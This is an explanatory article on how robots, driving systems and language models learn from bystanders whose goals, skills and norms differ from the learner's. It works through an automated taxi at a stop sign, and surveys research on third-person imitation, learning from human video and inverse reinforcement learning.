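# Learning conduct from bystanders whose goals and norms differ from the learner's

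## What is learning from bystanders, and how does it differ from being taught?

Learning from bystanders is a form of machine learning in which a system, the learner, improves its own conduct by watching people or machines that act for their own purposes and are not trying to teach it. It is part of the wider field of imitation learning, where anyone whose behaviour serves as training data is called a demonstrator. Often the demonstrator is a willing helper, such as an operator who guides a robot arm through a task. Bystanders are far more numerous than helpers, but their behaviour mixes skill that the learner can use with goals it does not share, violations of rules and actions that the bystander's job permitted.

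For example, an automated taxi might be waiting at a stop sign on a side street to enter a main road. In a few minutes, it watches three vehicles. A commuter on the main road turns left across oncoming traffic. A driver on the opposite side street rolls through the stop sign there at walking pace. Then an ambulance on call passes that same sign with its siren on, without stopping.

The taxi can learn from the commuter how large a gap in traffic is enough for a left turn, where to wait in the middle of the junction, and how fast to take the curve. It should not learn to turn left, because the commuter did so to get to the office and the taxi's passenger may be going right.

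The driver who rolls through without stopping is harder to classify as a good or bad example. Someone who does this every morning probably knows where a parked van hides cyclists and how early a car on the main road comes into view. A taxi learning from this driver would benefit from that knowledge but shouldn't copy the failure to stop. It can still learn to expect that some drivers will roll through, and brake for them. Chen and Krähenbühl (2022), in *Learning from All Vehicles*, trained a simulated car on the paths of every vehicle around it. The car then used the same model to predict where the others would go and to stop before a collision.

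The ambulance crew broke no rule, because in most places the law lets an emergency vehicle on call pass a stop sign under certain conditions. The taxi can learn from how the crew checks the road before entering it and from how other cars make room, but the exemption doesn't apply to the taxi.

### Basic terms

Researchers usually describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of five things:

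$$M = \langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states. Each state specifies where each vehicle is, how fast it is moving and what the signs require. $A$ is the set of actions, such as braking, waiting or turning. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. For example, if the taxi edges forward, the oncoming car may or may not slow down. $R$ is the reward function, a numerical description of what an actor is trying to achieve. The commuter's reward function might give some points for getting across, subtract a little for every second of delay and subtract an enormous amount for a collision.

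The last item, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards worth less the later they come. With a factor of 0.9 per second, getting across in ten seconds is worth about a third as much as getting across now, so the driver will take a tight gap. With 0.99, it is worth about nine tenths as much, so the driver loses little by waiting.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The commuter's policy might include waiting nine times in ten when an oncoming car is four seconds away. A feature is a measurable property that rewards can depend on, such as the gap in seconds, the speed at the stop line or the time lost so far. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features. This suits the junction because all three drivers face the same features and differ mainly in the weights. The ambulance crew puts a very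 large weight on time, and the commuter puts a moderate one on it.

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) describes behavioural cloning as one of two main lines of work on imitation. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, without considering the demonstrator's reasons. If 30 in 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign, an accurate clone that draws its actions from the predicted probabilities will roll through about 30% of the time.

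The other line of work, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been a good choice. The learner can then use that function to plan its own actions. For the driver at the stop sign, the function might include a small penalty for breaking the rule and a larger one for losing time, though other reward functions would explain the same behaviour equally well.

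A constraint is a limit on behaviour that holds whatever the goal, such as "halt at the stop sign". A penalty in the reward function is weaker, because a driver in enough of a hurry would accept the penalty and drive on. For this reason, researchers usually represent norms formally as constraints. Norms are the rules of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, whether written law or custom. Role-specific norms hold only for actors in a certain position. One example is an ambulance crew's permission to pass the stop sign without halting.

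### Six ways in which a bystander can differ from the learner

| Difference | At the junction | If the taxi copies regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint and body | The taxi sees the commuter's car from outside, without the view through its windscreen or the movements of its pedals. The ambulance is also heavier than the taxi. | It has no recorded actions to copy, or it copies movements that do not suit its own size and brakes. |
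| Goal | The commuter is heading for an office on the left. | It turns left with a passenger who is going right. |
| Competence | A novice misjudges the speed of an oncoming car. | It repeats the misjudgement. |
| Respect for rules | A driver rolls through the stop sign. | It rolls through too. |
| Role | The ambulance crew may pass the sign while on call. | It acts on a permission that it does not have. |
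| Information | The commuter can see past the van that blocks the taxi's view. | It drives into a gap without being able to tell that the gap is safe. |

On viewpoint, Chen and Krähenbühl note that a recording car lacks the sensor readings, control commands and higher-level goals of the vehicles around it. Researchers call imitation under such conditions third-person imitation. The last row of the table concerns hidden context, the facts that guided the demonstrator's action but are missing from the learner's data.

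These differences are hard to tell apart because they produce similar behavior. Suppose a camera records a car crossing the stop line without halting. The driver may have been in a hurry, may never halt there, or may be a novice who missed the sign. The car could be an unmarked police car on call. An officer just outside the frame may also have waved the driver through, in which case the taxi should do the same when an officer waves. The taxi should not learn the same lesson in all five cases, even though the recording is identical.

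### Doing and showing

A teacher could clear up much of this. With a pupil watching, a driving instructor stops at the line for longer than necessary, looks both ways conspicuously, and does not roll through the stop sign. A bystander has no reason to drive this way for a learner's benefit.

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) builds a formal problem around this, with driving as the motivating case. It studies "no-reward demonstrations", which are behavioural data of mixed and unknown quality from other agents. The learner does not know these agents' goals or expertise, and they have "no incentive to educate the controlled agent". The data include no rewards and no statement of what each agent was trying to do. The method separates the features that all the agents share from each agent's preferences. The formal problem is narrower than the junction example, however. It assumes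 that the learner has the states, the actions and a label identifying who produced each record, which removes most of the viewpoint problem. It also leaves out rules and roles.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) measured how much the intention to teach changes what people do, in two experiments with sixty online participants each. In the first, participants moved across a grid with three possible goal squares. The researchers told all of them where the reward was. They paid the Do group for reaching it. The Show group's bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know the location did at the task after seeing their moves.

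People in the Show group approached the goal by a path that ruled out the other squares more often than people in the Do group (on 1.82 of 3 scored trials per goal, compared with 1.05), even though entering the right square was enough to reveal the location.

The second experiment was about which tiles were safe, which is closer to the taxi's problem. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either harmless or lost the participant two points, and participants practised on all eight combinations. Both groups then learned which colours were safe and earned points for their own route to a goal. The Show group also knew that another person would watch the route and use what they learned on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

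People in the Do group took efficient routes, while those in the Show group wandered on purpose. The Show group crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group.

Someone who takes the short way over orange tiles shows that orange is safe but doesn't show whether purple is, just as a commuter who never uses the bus lane doesn't show whether taxis may use it. Both groups earned about the same on their own routes, because extra steps over safe tiles carry no penalty in this game. In traffic a detour takes time, so people presumably have a stronger reason to choose the short, less informative route.

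The wandering helped both an algorithm and human observers learn. Ho and colleagues gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not model teaching, and it recovered the true tile values better from showing than from doing. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) presented 464 routes from the tile game to new participants and asked which colours were safe. A route from the Show group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. Telling participants that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised them by a factor of only 1.14.

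A learner that treats everyone it watches as a teacher infers more from each action, but it can become too confident when the person isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) explains this with a robot that knows the pavement is allowed and must work out from one person's walk whether the grass is too. A teacher would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is, so if a teacher stays on the pavement, the robot can conclude that the grass is forbidden. An ordinary walker who may use either picks the pavement half the time. If the robot starts at even odds, seeing this walker on the pavement should raise its probability that the grass is forbidden to only two in three. If it mistakes the walker for a teacher, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, even though it may be allowed.

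Milli and Dragan also proved a general ranking for tasks in which person and robot share the same payoff. Taking a teacher for an ordinary actor never does worse than taking an ordinary actor for a teacher. The argument has two steps:

- A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary actor, because the teacher adapts to that very robot.
- With an ordinary actor, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its expectation is correct.

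The second step needs no cooperation from the person, so it carries over to bystanders. In the tile game data, the plain reading did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suspect this is because people vary too much in how they teach. The safer assumption for the taxi is that the commuter is simply driving to work.

A bystander with a different goal can still be useful to learn from. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which participants needed an amulet to reach a treasure chest but did not know which of several wizards held it. They could search for themselves or spend turns watching a better-informed character, who might be after another chest but could still reveal the right wizard on the way. Participants watched when the character's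 likely goal and knowledge made this worth the time, and otherwise searched on their own.

### Why researchers use bystander data

The attraction is supply and price. Three fields draw on such data: robotics, driving and language models.

In robotics, *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all public recordings of remotely operated robots total about 20,000 hours, while a single collection of video of human activity holds a million. Recording robot data requires a robot, a trained operator and a staged scene, and even a low-cost station costs around $20,000, whereas human video can be filmed with a camera or downloaded. Ma and colleagues trained one version of a model on 5,000 hours of robot data and another on 5,000 hours of first-person human video, then trained both on the same small set of robot recordings. The version that began with human video predicted robot actions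 better, especially on tasks missing from that final set. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found human video better from 500 to 5,000 hours, but at 100 hours robot data kept a small lead in two of three test settings. The advantage of human video therefore depends on having a lot of it, and both projects still needed robot recordings at the end of training.

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) learned a driving policy from traffic-camera recordings alone. In *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled YouTube videos to train the part of a driving system that interprets the road. *Learning by Watching*, by Zhang and Ohn-Bar (2021), is the closest match to the taxi, because its simulated car learned from the other vehicles it saw. With ten minutes of recorded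 driving, it completed 52% of its test drives in regular traffic, compared with 46% for ordinary cloning, which used an hour of the car's own record. Zhang and Ohn-Bar concede that real drivers may be less expert than their method assumes.

A system can learn to drive without imitating people. *DriveZero* (2026) notes that most systems that map camera images to driving imitate logs of human driving, which rarely contain dangerous deviations or recoveries from them. Its system instead learned by trial and error in simulation, without human trajectories, and beat the human driver on a standard planning benchmark.

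Language models use bystander data on the largest scale. DeepSeek (2026) trained the two models of its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments. People wrote much of the text in collections this large for colleagues, customers or strangers, without intending to teach a model. Models that operate computers can also learn from screen recordings. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, and training on them raised a model's success rate on a set of computer tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. Tutorials are a borderline case because their makers intend to teach, but they teach humans and leave out what those viewers already know.

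## How can a learner use behaviour that it sees only from outside?

The automated taxi records its own driving as camera images together with the steering angle and brake pressure. It has no such record of the commuter's left turn, and the commuter's car differs from the taxi in size and brakes. Researchers use the term "correspondence problem" for the task of matching another actor's situations and movements to one's own.

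Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, studied a simplified version in which a perfect match exists. In their example, a video game moves to a brighter monitor, and each picture on the new screen has exactly one counterpart on the old one, but the learner doesn't know which. They proved that the learner can find the match efficiently from recordings of an expert playing on the new monitor, even if the recordings omit the key presses, provided the game has no near-symmetries. A learner that explores without such recordings may settle on a wrong match.

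A crossroads has this kind of symmetry because it looks almost the same after a quarter turn. A taxi that mistook the side street for the main road would drive past the stop sign as if it had priority.

A taxi doesn't perfectly match a commuter's car, or a robot a person, so practical methods look for a description of the scene that is much the same for both.

### Removing the viewpoint from the features

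Stadie and colleagues tried to learn such a description from raw images. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning, which alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier estimates how likely it is that a situation comes from the expert's behaviour rather than the learner's. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses that estimate as the policy's reward, which pushes the policy towards situations that look like the expert's. Once the imitation is good, the classifier can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

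This fails when the two sets of images come from different surroundings, or domains. If the expert's videos show the scene from the left and the learner's show it from the right, the classifier can separate them by the background alone. The learner then gets a low reward whatever it does, so the reward no longer indicates what to improve.

Stadie and colleagues changed the procedure as follows:

1. They recorded both a skilled and an unskilled policy in the expert's domain and labelled them. Without the unskilled examples, "skilled" and "filmed from the expert's side" would mean the same thing to the classifier.
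2. A network called the feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, the features.
3. One classifier predicts from the features whether the behaviour is skilled.
4. A second classifier predicts from the same features which domain the image came from.
5. Both classifiers learn to reduce their own errors. Training normally adjusts the feature extractor to help them both, by means of a correction signal called the gradient. Here the gradient from the domain classifier reaches the extractor with its sign reversed, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes the domain harder to predict.
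6. The estimate of skill becomes the reward for the policy, which practises in its own domain and supplies new images for the next round.

The classifiers and the extractor train on a combined loss, a measure of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(D_R(\sigma_t, \sigma_{t+4}),\, c\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(D_D(G(\sigma_t)),\, d\big)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ stands for the features of the image at time $t$, $c$ for the label "skilled" or "unskilled", and $d$ for the domain. $D_R$ is the skill classifier and $D_D$ the domain classifier. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. $G$ passes the features on unchanged but reverses the gradient during backpropagation. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to removing domain information.

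The skill classifier receives two images, four time steps apart, because a single image often doesn't show skill. A point far from its target may have a bad policy or just an unlucky start. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023) cite a clearer case from earlier work, in which the task is to run clockwise in a circle. Single snapshots of a clockwise runner and an anticlockwise one show the same positions.

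Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

| Task | What differed between the domains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | Camera angle (by about 40 degrees) and target colour | Learned. Reward fell fairly steadily as the angle grew. |
| Reach a spot with a two-jointed arm | Camera angle (by about 40 degrees), arm length and target colour | Learned. The effect of the angle was erratic. |
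| Balance a pendulum | Colour of the pole only | Learned. The method failed when the camera angle changed as well. |

A policy trained on first-person data and then moved to the other viewpoint failed badly. First-person imitation, an easier problem, did better than the third-person method, but not by much. Removing the domain classifier hurt performance on all three tasks, while the second image helped only a little. The test environments were very simple, and the evidence consists of learning curves averaged over five runs.

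The bigger restriction for the taxi is that the method assumes both parties have the same goal. Images of a commuter turning left would produce a reward for turning left, even when the taxi's passenger needs to go right. The method also needs driving examples labelled as unskilled, and the driving that the taxi observes is unlabelled.

### Inferring the missing actions

The learner can also infer the demonstrator's actions with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one observation to the next. The learner can train this model on its own record, where it knows the actions, and then apply it to recordings of others. The estimated actions make behavioural cloning possible on videos that have no recorded actions.

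Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Video PreTraining* (2022) to train a system to play Minecraft. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, then used these sessions to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video. The model labelled a much larger set of gameplay videos from the internet with actions, and a policy learned to predict those actions. Inferring an action afterwards is easier than choosing one, because the model can use the frames that follow. If a block of wood breaks in the next frame, the player was probably hitting it.

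Minecraft suits the method unusually well because all players see the world through the same kind of screen and act through the same keys, so the learner has to infer only their actions. Zhang and Ohn-Bar considered inferring other drivers' steering, throttle and brake in the same way, but in practice found the task ill-posed, meaning the data didn't determine an answer. A car that slows down may be braking or coasting uphill, and the same pressure on the pedal stops a small car sooner than a loaded van.

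Human hands and robot grippers don't share a set of commands that a learner could infer, so some researchers use latent actions, which are short codes for what changed between two video frames. A network learns the codes from video without recorded commands. Ideally, a hand that moves a cup to the right and a gripper that does the same produce similar codes. The policy can then learn from human video which code should come next, and the system learns to turn codes into motor commands from a smaller set of robot recordings.

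In *DreamX* (2026), a robot learned to close drawers. Robot recordings showed two arrangements of open drawers, while a third, with only the upper drawer open, appeared only in human videos. The robot completed every reaching and pushing step in that third arrangement. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) found that adding human videos improved performance by 20 percentage points on average, and that they still helped when there were 50 robot demonstrations of a task. With human videos alone, though, the robot succeeded only about 20% of the time. An analysis of its failures found that the videos mainly improved high-level planning, such as knowing where an object should go, and helped less with how to handle it.

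### Robots that learn from human video

Early work used human video mainly to train a robot's vision. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) cites R3M, which learned image features from first-person video. Those features raised success at handling objects by over 20% compared with training from scratch. Newer systems also learn from the person's movements. Software tracks the hands in three dimensions, and the position and orientation of the wrist or palm stand in for those of the robot's gripper.

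Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a model on human video and robot data at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They treated the human as one more type of robot, with no special step to align the two bodies. The model learned how the hands moved and which subtask came next from human video, but it learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. Half of the final training data came from people and half from robots doing the most similar task.

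The egg task shows most clearly what the videos added. The robot data covered packing eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed people sorting them by colour. Without the videos, the robot placed eggs in the cartons more or less at random and got 57% right, compared with 78% when it had the videos.

Models gained from human video only if they had first trained on robot data from many scenes and tasks. With more varied training, their internal representations of human and robot scenes began to overlap, although they hadn't been trained to do this. Kareer and colleagues suggest that this overlap made the transfer possible, but the evidence is correlational.

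The people in those videos wore head cameras, repeated set tasks on instruction and kept their hands in view, so they weren't bystanders. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) came closer to learning from bystanders in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, which used 532 cooking videos of people moving naturally and doing different tasks from the robot's. The method used by Kareer and colleagues, with one set of action layers for all bodies, did poorly on this footage. The robot succeeded in 17.5% of trials when human and robot actions shared layers, compared with about 42% when they had separate layers. A cook and a robot may need to move differently to handle the same pan, but shared layers push the model towards the same movement for both.

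*Open-HumanWAM* used far more footage, most of it from the internet. It kept about 41,000 of the 90,000 hours from its main source, and dropped scenes with hidden hands, jerky motion or long pauses.

| Project | Human video | Test | Without the video | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours, filmed for the purpose | Tidying a spice rack | 32% | 71% |
| | | Tidying a dresser | 25% | 50% |
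| | | Clearing a table | 53% | 63% |
| | | Sorting eggs | 57% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | 28 hours of everyday cooking | Six tasks, robot data from 3 settings per task | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| | | The same tasks, robot data from 10 settings | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 45,900 hours, mostly from the internet | 20 tasks without further training | 20.0% | 30.5% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and robots differ. In Li and colleagues' work, the benefit of human video shrinks as the amount of robot data grows, which suggests that the video partly substitutes for robot recordings.

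Human data helps robots less with fine movements than with large ones. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of robot training fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where a robot's wrist should go fell by 9.6% to 20.2%, depending on the model and the robot data. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. Success on simulated tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Yuan and colleagues suspect that only large movements transfer because human and robot bodies differ and hand tracking is inaccurate.

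Tracking errors matter. Li and colleagues got their accurate hand positions from several cameras around the cook, which a typical internet video doesn't have. With estimates from a single camera, the success rate fell from about 42% to 24.7%, which was still twice the result without human video.

Other projects convert the human's behaviour before the robot learns from it. *EgoEngine* (2026) turns a video of a person into an artificial robot demonstration. Changing only the look of the images gave almost no success, mostly because the robot grasped objects in the wrong pose. Changing both the images and the movements worked as well as real robot demonstrations, or better, on two of four tasks. *VioLA* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on human data. Its policy predicts body and hand movements, and a separate controller works out how the robot's body can make them. The robot succeeded in all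 30 trials of posture and movement, and in 31 of 35 trials with objects, without extra training for any task.

Most of these systems deal with the difference in goals by attaching a goal to each recording. A caption might describe a clip as putting a cup on a shelf, so that the model learns how to do this when asked rather than to do it whenever it sees a cup. Yuan and colleagues found that cutting the captions down to one verb and one noun made the robot's predictions worse. *Open-HumanWAM* also used pictures of the desired result, and the same policy arranged objects differently depending on the picture.

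### Cars that learn from other cars

Driving is in some ways easier than handling objects, because cars have similar bodies and a map seen from above looks the same whoever is driving. *Learning by Watching*, by Zhang and Ohn-Bar, uses such a map, produced from the learner's sensors, with separate layers for the road, lane markings, pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. To reconstruct what another driver faced, the system shifts and rotates the map until the other car is where the learner's own car usually appears.

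The reconstructed view has gaps wherever something blocked the learner's sensors. Suppose the commuter brakes for a cyclist whom the taxi can't see. The taxi's reconstruction shows a clear road, so braking looks like the right response to one. Zhang and Ohn-Bar therefore added a visibility map marking the areas that the learner's car couldn't observe. With an hour of driving data, the map raised the share of completed drives in regular traffic from 64% to 92%. But in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, the version with the map completed 40% of drives, compared with 60% for the version without it.

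The system represents the other car's actions as waypoints, the positions that the car passed through over the next moments. A simple controller then calculates how the learner's own car should steer, accelerate and brake to follow a similar path, so there is no need to guess how the other driver used the pedals. The system also labels each watched car with a command such as "left", based on how it crossed the junction, so the commuter's turn becomes an example of how to turn left when the route calls for it.

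Because the observed waypoints may be wrong or hard to explain, Zhang and Ohn-Bar mixed them with the predictions of a model trained only on the learner's own driving:

$$\hat{w}^* = \beta w^* + (1 - \beta)\hat{w}$$

Here $w^*$ is the observed path, $\hat{w}$ is the own-car model's prediction, and $\beta$ sets how far to trust the observation. When the researchers added artificial noise to the waypoints, this correction raised the share of drives completed in regular traffic from 64% to 80%. It would presumably also pull a reckless driver's path towards ordinary driving, and weaken a useful manoeuvre that the learner had never performed itself.

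On an easier benchmark, the full system completed 92% of drives after training on 30 minutes of data, compared with 68% for cloning the driving of the learner's own car. All these tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, which supplied the object positions as input.

*Learning from All Vehicles*, by Chen and Krähenbühl, does without that last convenience. The system uses cameras and a laser scanner. A perception network learns to detect vehicles and mark the road. Training it to detect the learner's own car as well makes the features around that car resemble those around any other. For each vehicle, the system cuts out the surrounding patch of the feature map, rotates it to match the vehicle's direction of travel and passes it to one shared motion planner.

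The planner produces a separate path for each command, such as turning left or going straight. Chen and Krähenbühl didn't infer a command for the other vehicles by a fixed rule, because they expected the result to be ambiguous and noisy. They used this loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{c} \lVert y - M(f, c) \rVert_1\right]$$

In this formula, $y$ is the path the other vehicle took, $f$ the features around it, and $M(f, c)$ the planner's path for command $c$. The loss measures the distance between the real path and each planned one, and uses only the smallest distance. Suppose that for the commuter's turn the "left" path is off by 3 metres in total, the "straight" path by 25 and the "right" path by 40. Training then improves only the "left" path.

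Early in training, when all the paths are poor, one command could match everything. To prevent this, the weight on other vehicles starts close to zero and rises over time.

A separate classifier decides when to brake for traffic lights and hazards, and it can add braking to the plan but can't remove any. It learns only from the brake record of the learner's own car, which a driving program controlled, so another driver who rolls through a stop sign can't teach it to brake less. That driver's example can still affect the speeds that the shared planner learns.

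The system scored 61.85 on the public CARLA leaderboard, 25 points above the previous best entry. The score is based on how much of each route a car completes, with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The two entries differed in many ways besides learning from other cars, so the 25-point gain doesn't measure how much that learning helped.

In a more direct comparison, the system completed 91.55% of its routes when it learned from all vehicles and 84.76% when it learned from its own car alone. Both figures varied by more than five points between runs. Chen and Krähenbühl had expected a larger difference, and they suggest that the perception training had already made the planner good at handling unfamiliar viewpoints. The system got a lower driving score when it learned from vehicles up to 25 metres away than when the limit was 15 metres, probably because the sensors capture distant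 cars poorly.

Simulated traffic is tidier than real traffic. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, used nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of real driving from four cities. A recording car often does little, for example when it waits at a red light while others turn in front of it. They kept only vehicles that were visible throughout a scene, stayed within 50 metres and were on the drivable part of the road. From these they drew at random, with a preference for vehicles that turned a lot:

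$$h_i = \sum_t \lvert \theta_i^t - \theta_i^{t-1} \rvert, \qquad P(i) = \frac{\exp(h_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j/\tau)}$$

The heading of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ is $\theta_i^t$, so $h_i$ adds up all its changes of direction. $P(i)$ is the chance of choosing that vehicle, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours vehicles that turn more. With $\tau = 0.5$, a commuter who turns left through 90 degrees is about 21 times as likely to be chosen as a car whose heading changes by 3 degrees. A very large $\tau$ gives every vehicle nearly the same chance.

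The researchers then redrew each scene from the chosen vehicle's position and added it to the training data of an existing planner. They tested the planner on difficult scenes, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Original scenes in training | Own car only | Best result with other vehicles | Setting that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.60 | 65.73 | Two vehicles per scene, $\tau = 0.5$ |
| 10,000 | 61.95 | 72.54 | One vehicle per scene, equal chances |
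| 100,000 | 74.81 | 77.38 | One vehicle per scene, $\tau = 0.5$ |

The best result with 1,000 scenes beat the own-car result with 10,000. It's less clear that the preference for turning caused the improvement. Choosing vehicles with equal probability lowered the score to 49.57 with 1,000 scenes, well below the own-car result, but worked best with 10,000. The table shows the best of three or four settings for each number of scenes, judged on the same test, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

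The selection rule measures how much a vehicle turns, not how well or how lawfully it is driven. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the selected drivers may be unsafe and leave filtering them out to later work.

### What may disappear along with the viewpoint

These methods succeed by discarding differences between the demonstrator and the learner. This is safe for camera angle but may not be for role, because features that don't encode who is acting could also omit the signs that an actor had special permission. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the experiments above tested it.

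If a taxi learns from an ambulance, the reversed gradient would push the feature extractor to remove the siren and blue lights, because they appear only in the ambulance's recordings and so make the two domains easy to tell apart. The remaining features would show a skilled driver passing a stop sign without halting, and the taxi would earn a reward for doing the same.

The driving systems could lose information about the siren more directly. *Learning by Watching* uses an overhead picture that has a layer for vehicles but none for emergency lights. The nuPlan planner receives only each vehicle's position, speed, heading and size, so it can't distinguish an ambulance on call from a fast van. Commands don't solve this either, because "straight" describes only where the ambulance went, and no command indicates an emergency call.

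There is some evidence that removing too much does harm. Stadie and colleagues found that a high value of $\lambda$ destroyed information that the skill classifier needed. Klein and colleagues proved a more general result for a learner that watches from several viewpoints and matches what it sees in each. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each view shows a linear transformation of those features, then:

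$$\left\lvert \langle w^*, \mu(\pi^E) - \mu(\pi^L) \rangle \right\rvert < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(\bar{A})} + \rho(\bar{A}; w^*)\,\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$$

The left side is the difference in total reward between the expert's policy $\pi^E$ and the learner's policy $\pi^L$. Here $w^*$ holds the reward weights, $\mu$ the expected feature totals, and $\bar{A}$ describes what all the views show together. In the first term on the right, $\epsilon$ is the error in matching what the views show, and $\sigma$ is small when the views show some differences only faintly. In the second term, $\rho$ measures how much the reward depends on features that no view shows, and the last factor is the largest possible difference in feature totals between two policies. Better imitation reduces only the first term, so a learner that perfectly copies everything it sees can still do badly because of features it can't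 see.

The problem is worse when the reward depends on a combination of features. Klein and colleagues proved that the loss then has no general limit, even if the views together contain all the information and the learner matches each one exactly. The ambulance example involves such a combination, because passing the sign is acceptable only with the siren on. If one camera recorded sirens and another recorded the stop line, a taxi could match each recording and still not learn that passing the sign requires a siren.

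The cooking video results suggest that a learner can benefit from others' behaviour while still keeping track of who acted. Li and colleagues got their best results by sharing what the human and the robot saw while keeping their actions in separate layers. However, they separated actors by body, and an ambulance and a delivery van can have nearly the same body but different goals and norms.

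## Can skill, goals and mistakes be told apart from behaviour alone?

Even if the taxi had solved the viewpoint problem and could predict how a particular driver would act in every situation at the junction, it would still have to work out whether a driver who rolls through the stop sign does so from haste, misjudgement or habit. A good deal of theory now addresses how far inverse reinforcement learning can distinguish such causes.

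### Many goals explain the same conduct

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

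$R$ lists the reward of each state. $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the driver's policy, and $P_a$ holds those under action $a$. $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the driver can expect from there on. The inequality therefore requires the driver's choice to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

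A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, fits every policy, because no choice is then worse than any other. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. That gives a single answer, but the data contain no evidence that it is the driver's real goal.

Rewards that aren't constant have a similar freedom. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied an operation now known as potential shaping:

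$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and the potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. If the discount factor is 0.9 per second and the potential is 10 in the middle of the junction and 0 everywhere else, a commuter who enters the middle gains an extra 9 points. Leaving a second later loses 10 points, which the discount reduces to 9, so the gain and loss cancel. If the commuter waits in the middle for one more second, the wait loses 0.9 points and the later exit loses 8.1, both after discounting, which together still cancel the gain.

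The additions to the reward cancel on every path, so the best policy stays the same. An observer therefore can't tell whether the commuter enjoys being in the middle of the junction or merely passes through it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from changes of scale, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

### Strong wishes and unsteady choices

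Real drivers don't do the same thing every time. Researchers often describe them with a softmax model, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen:

$$\Pr(\text{roll}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

$\Delta$ is the reward gap, or how much more total reward the driver expects from rolling through than from stopping. $\beta$ measures the driver's steadiness. When it is zero, the driver is equally likely to choose either option, and when it is high, the driver almost always takes the better one.

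Consider a driver who rolls through 80% of stop signs. The odds of rolling through are 4 to 1, so $\beta\Delta$, the driver's steadiness times the reward gap, must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. A steadiness of 1 with a reward gap of 1.386 gives this result, and so does a steadiness of 0.1 with a gap of 13.86. The driver may have a mild preference and act on it fairly steadily, or a strong one and act on it erratically. Watching the same driver at the same sign for another year wouldn't show which. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that such behaviour depends on the reward only through its product with steadiness, so a learner that assumes the wrong steadiness infers a rescaled reward.

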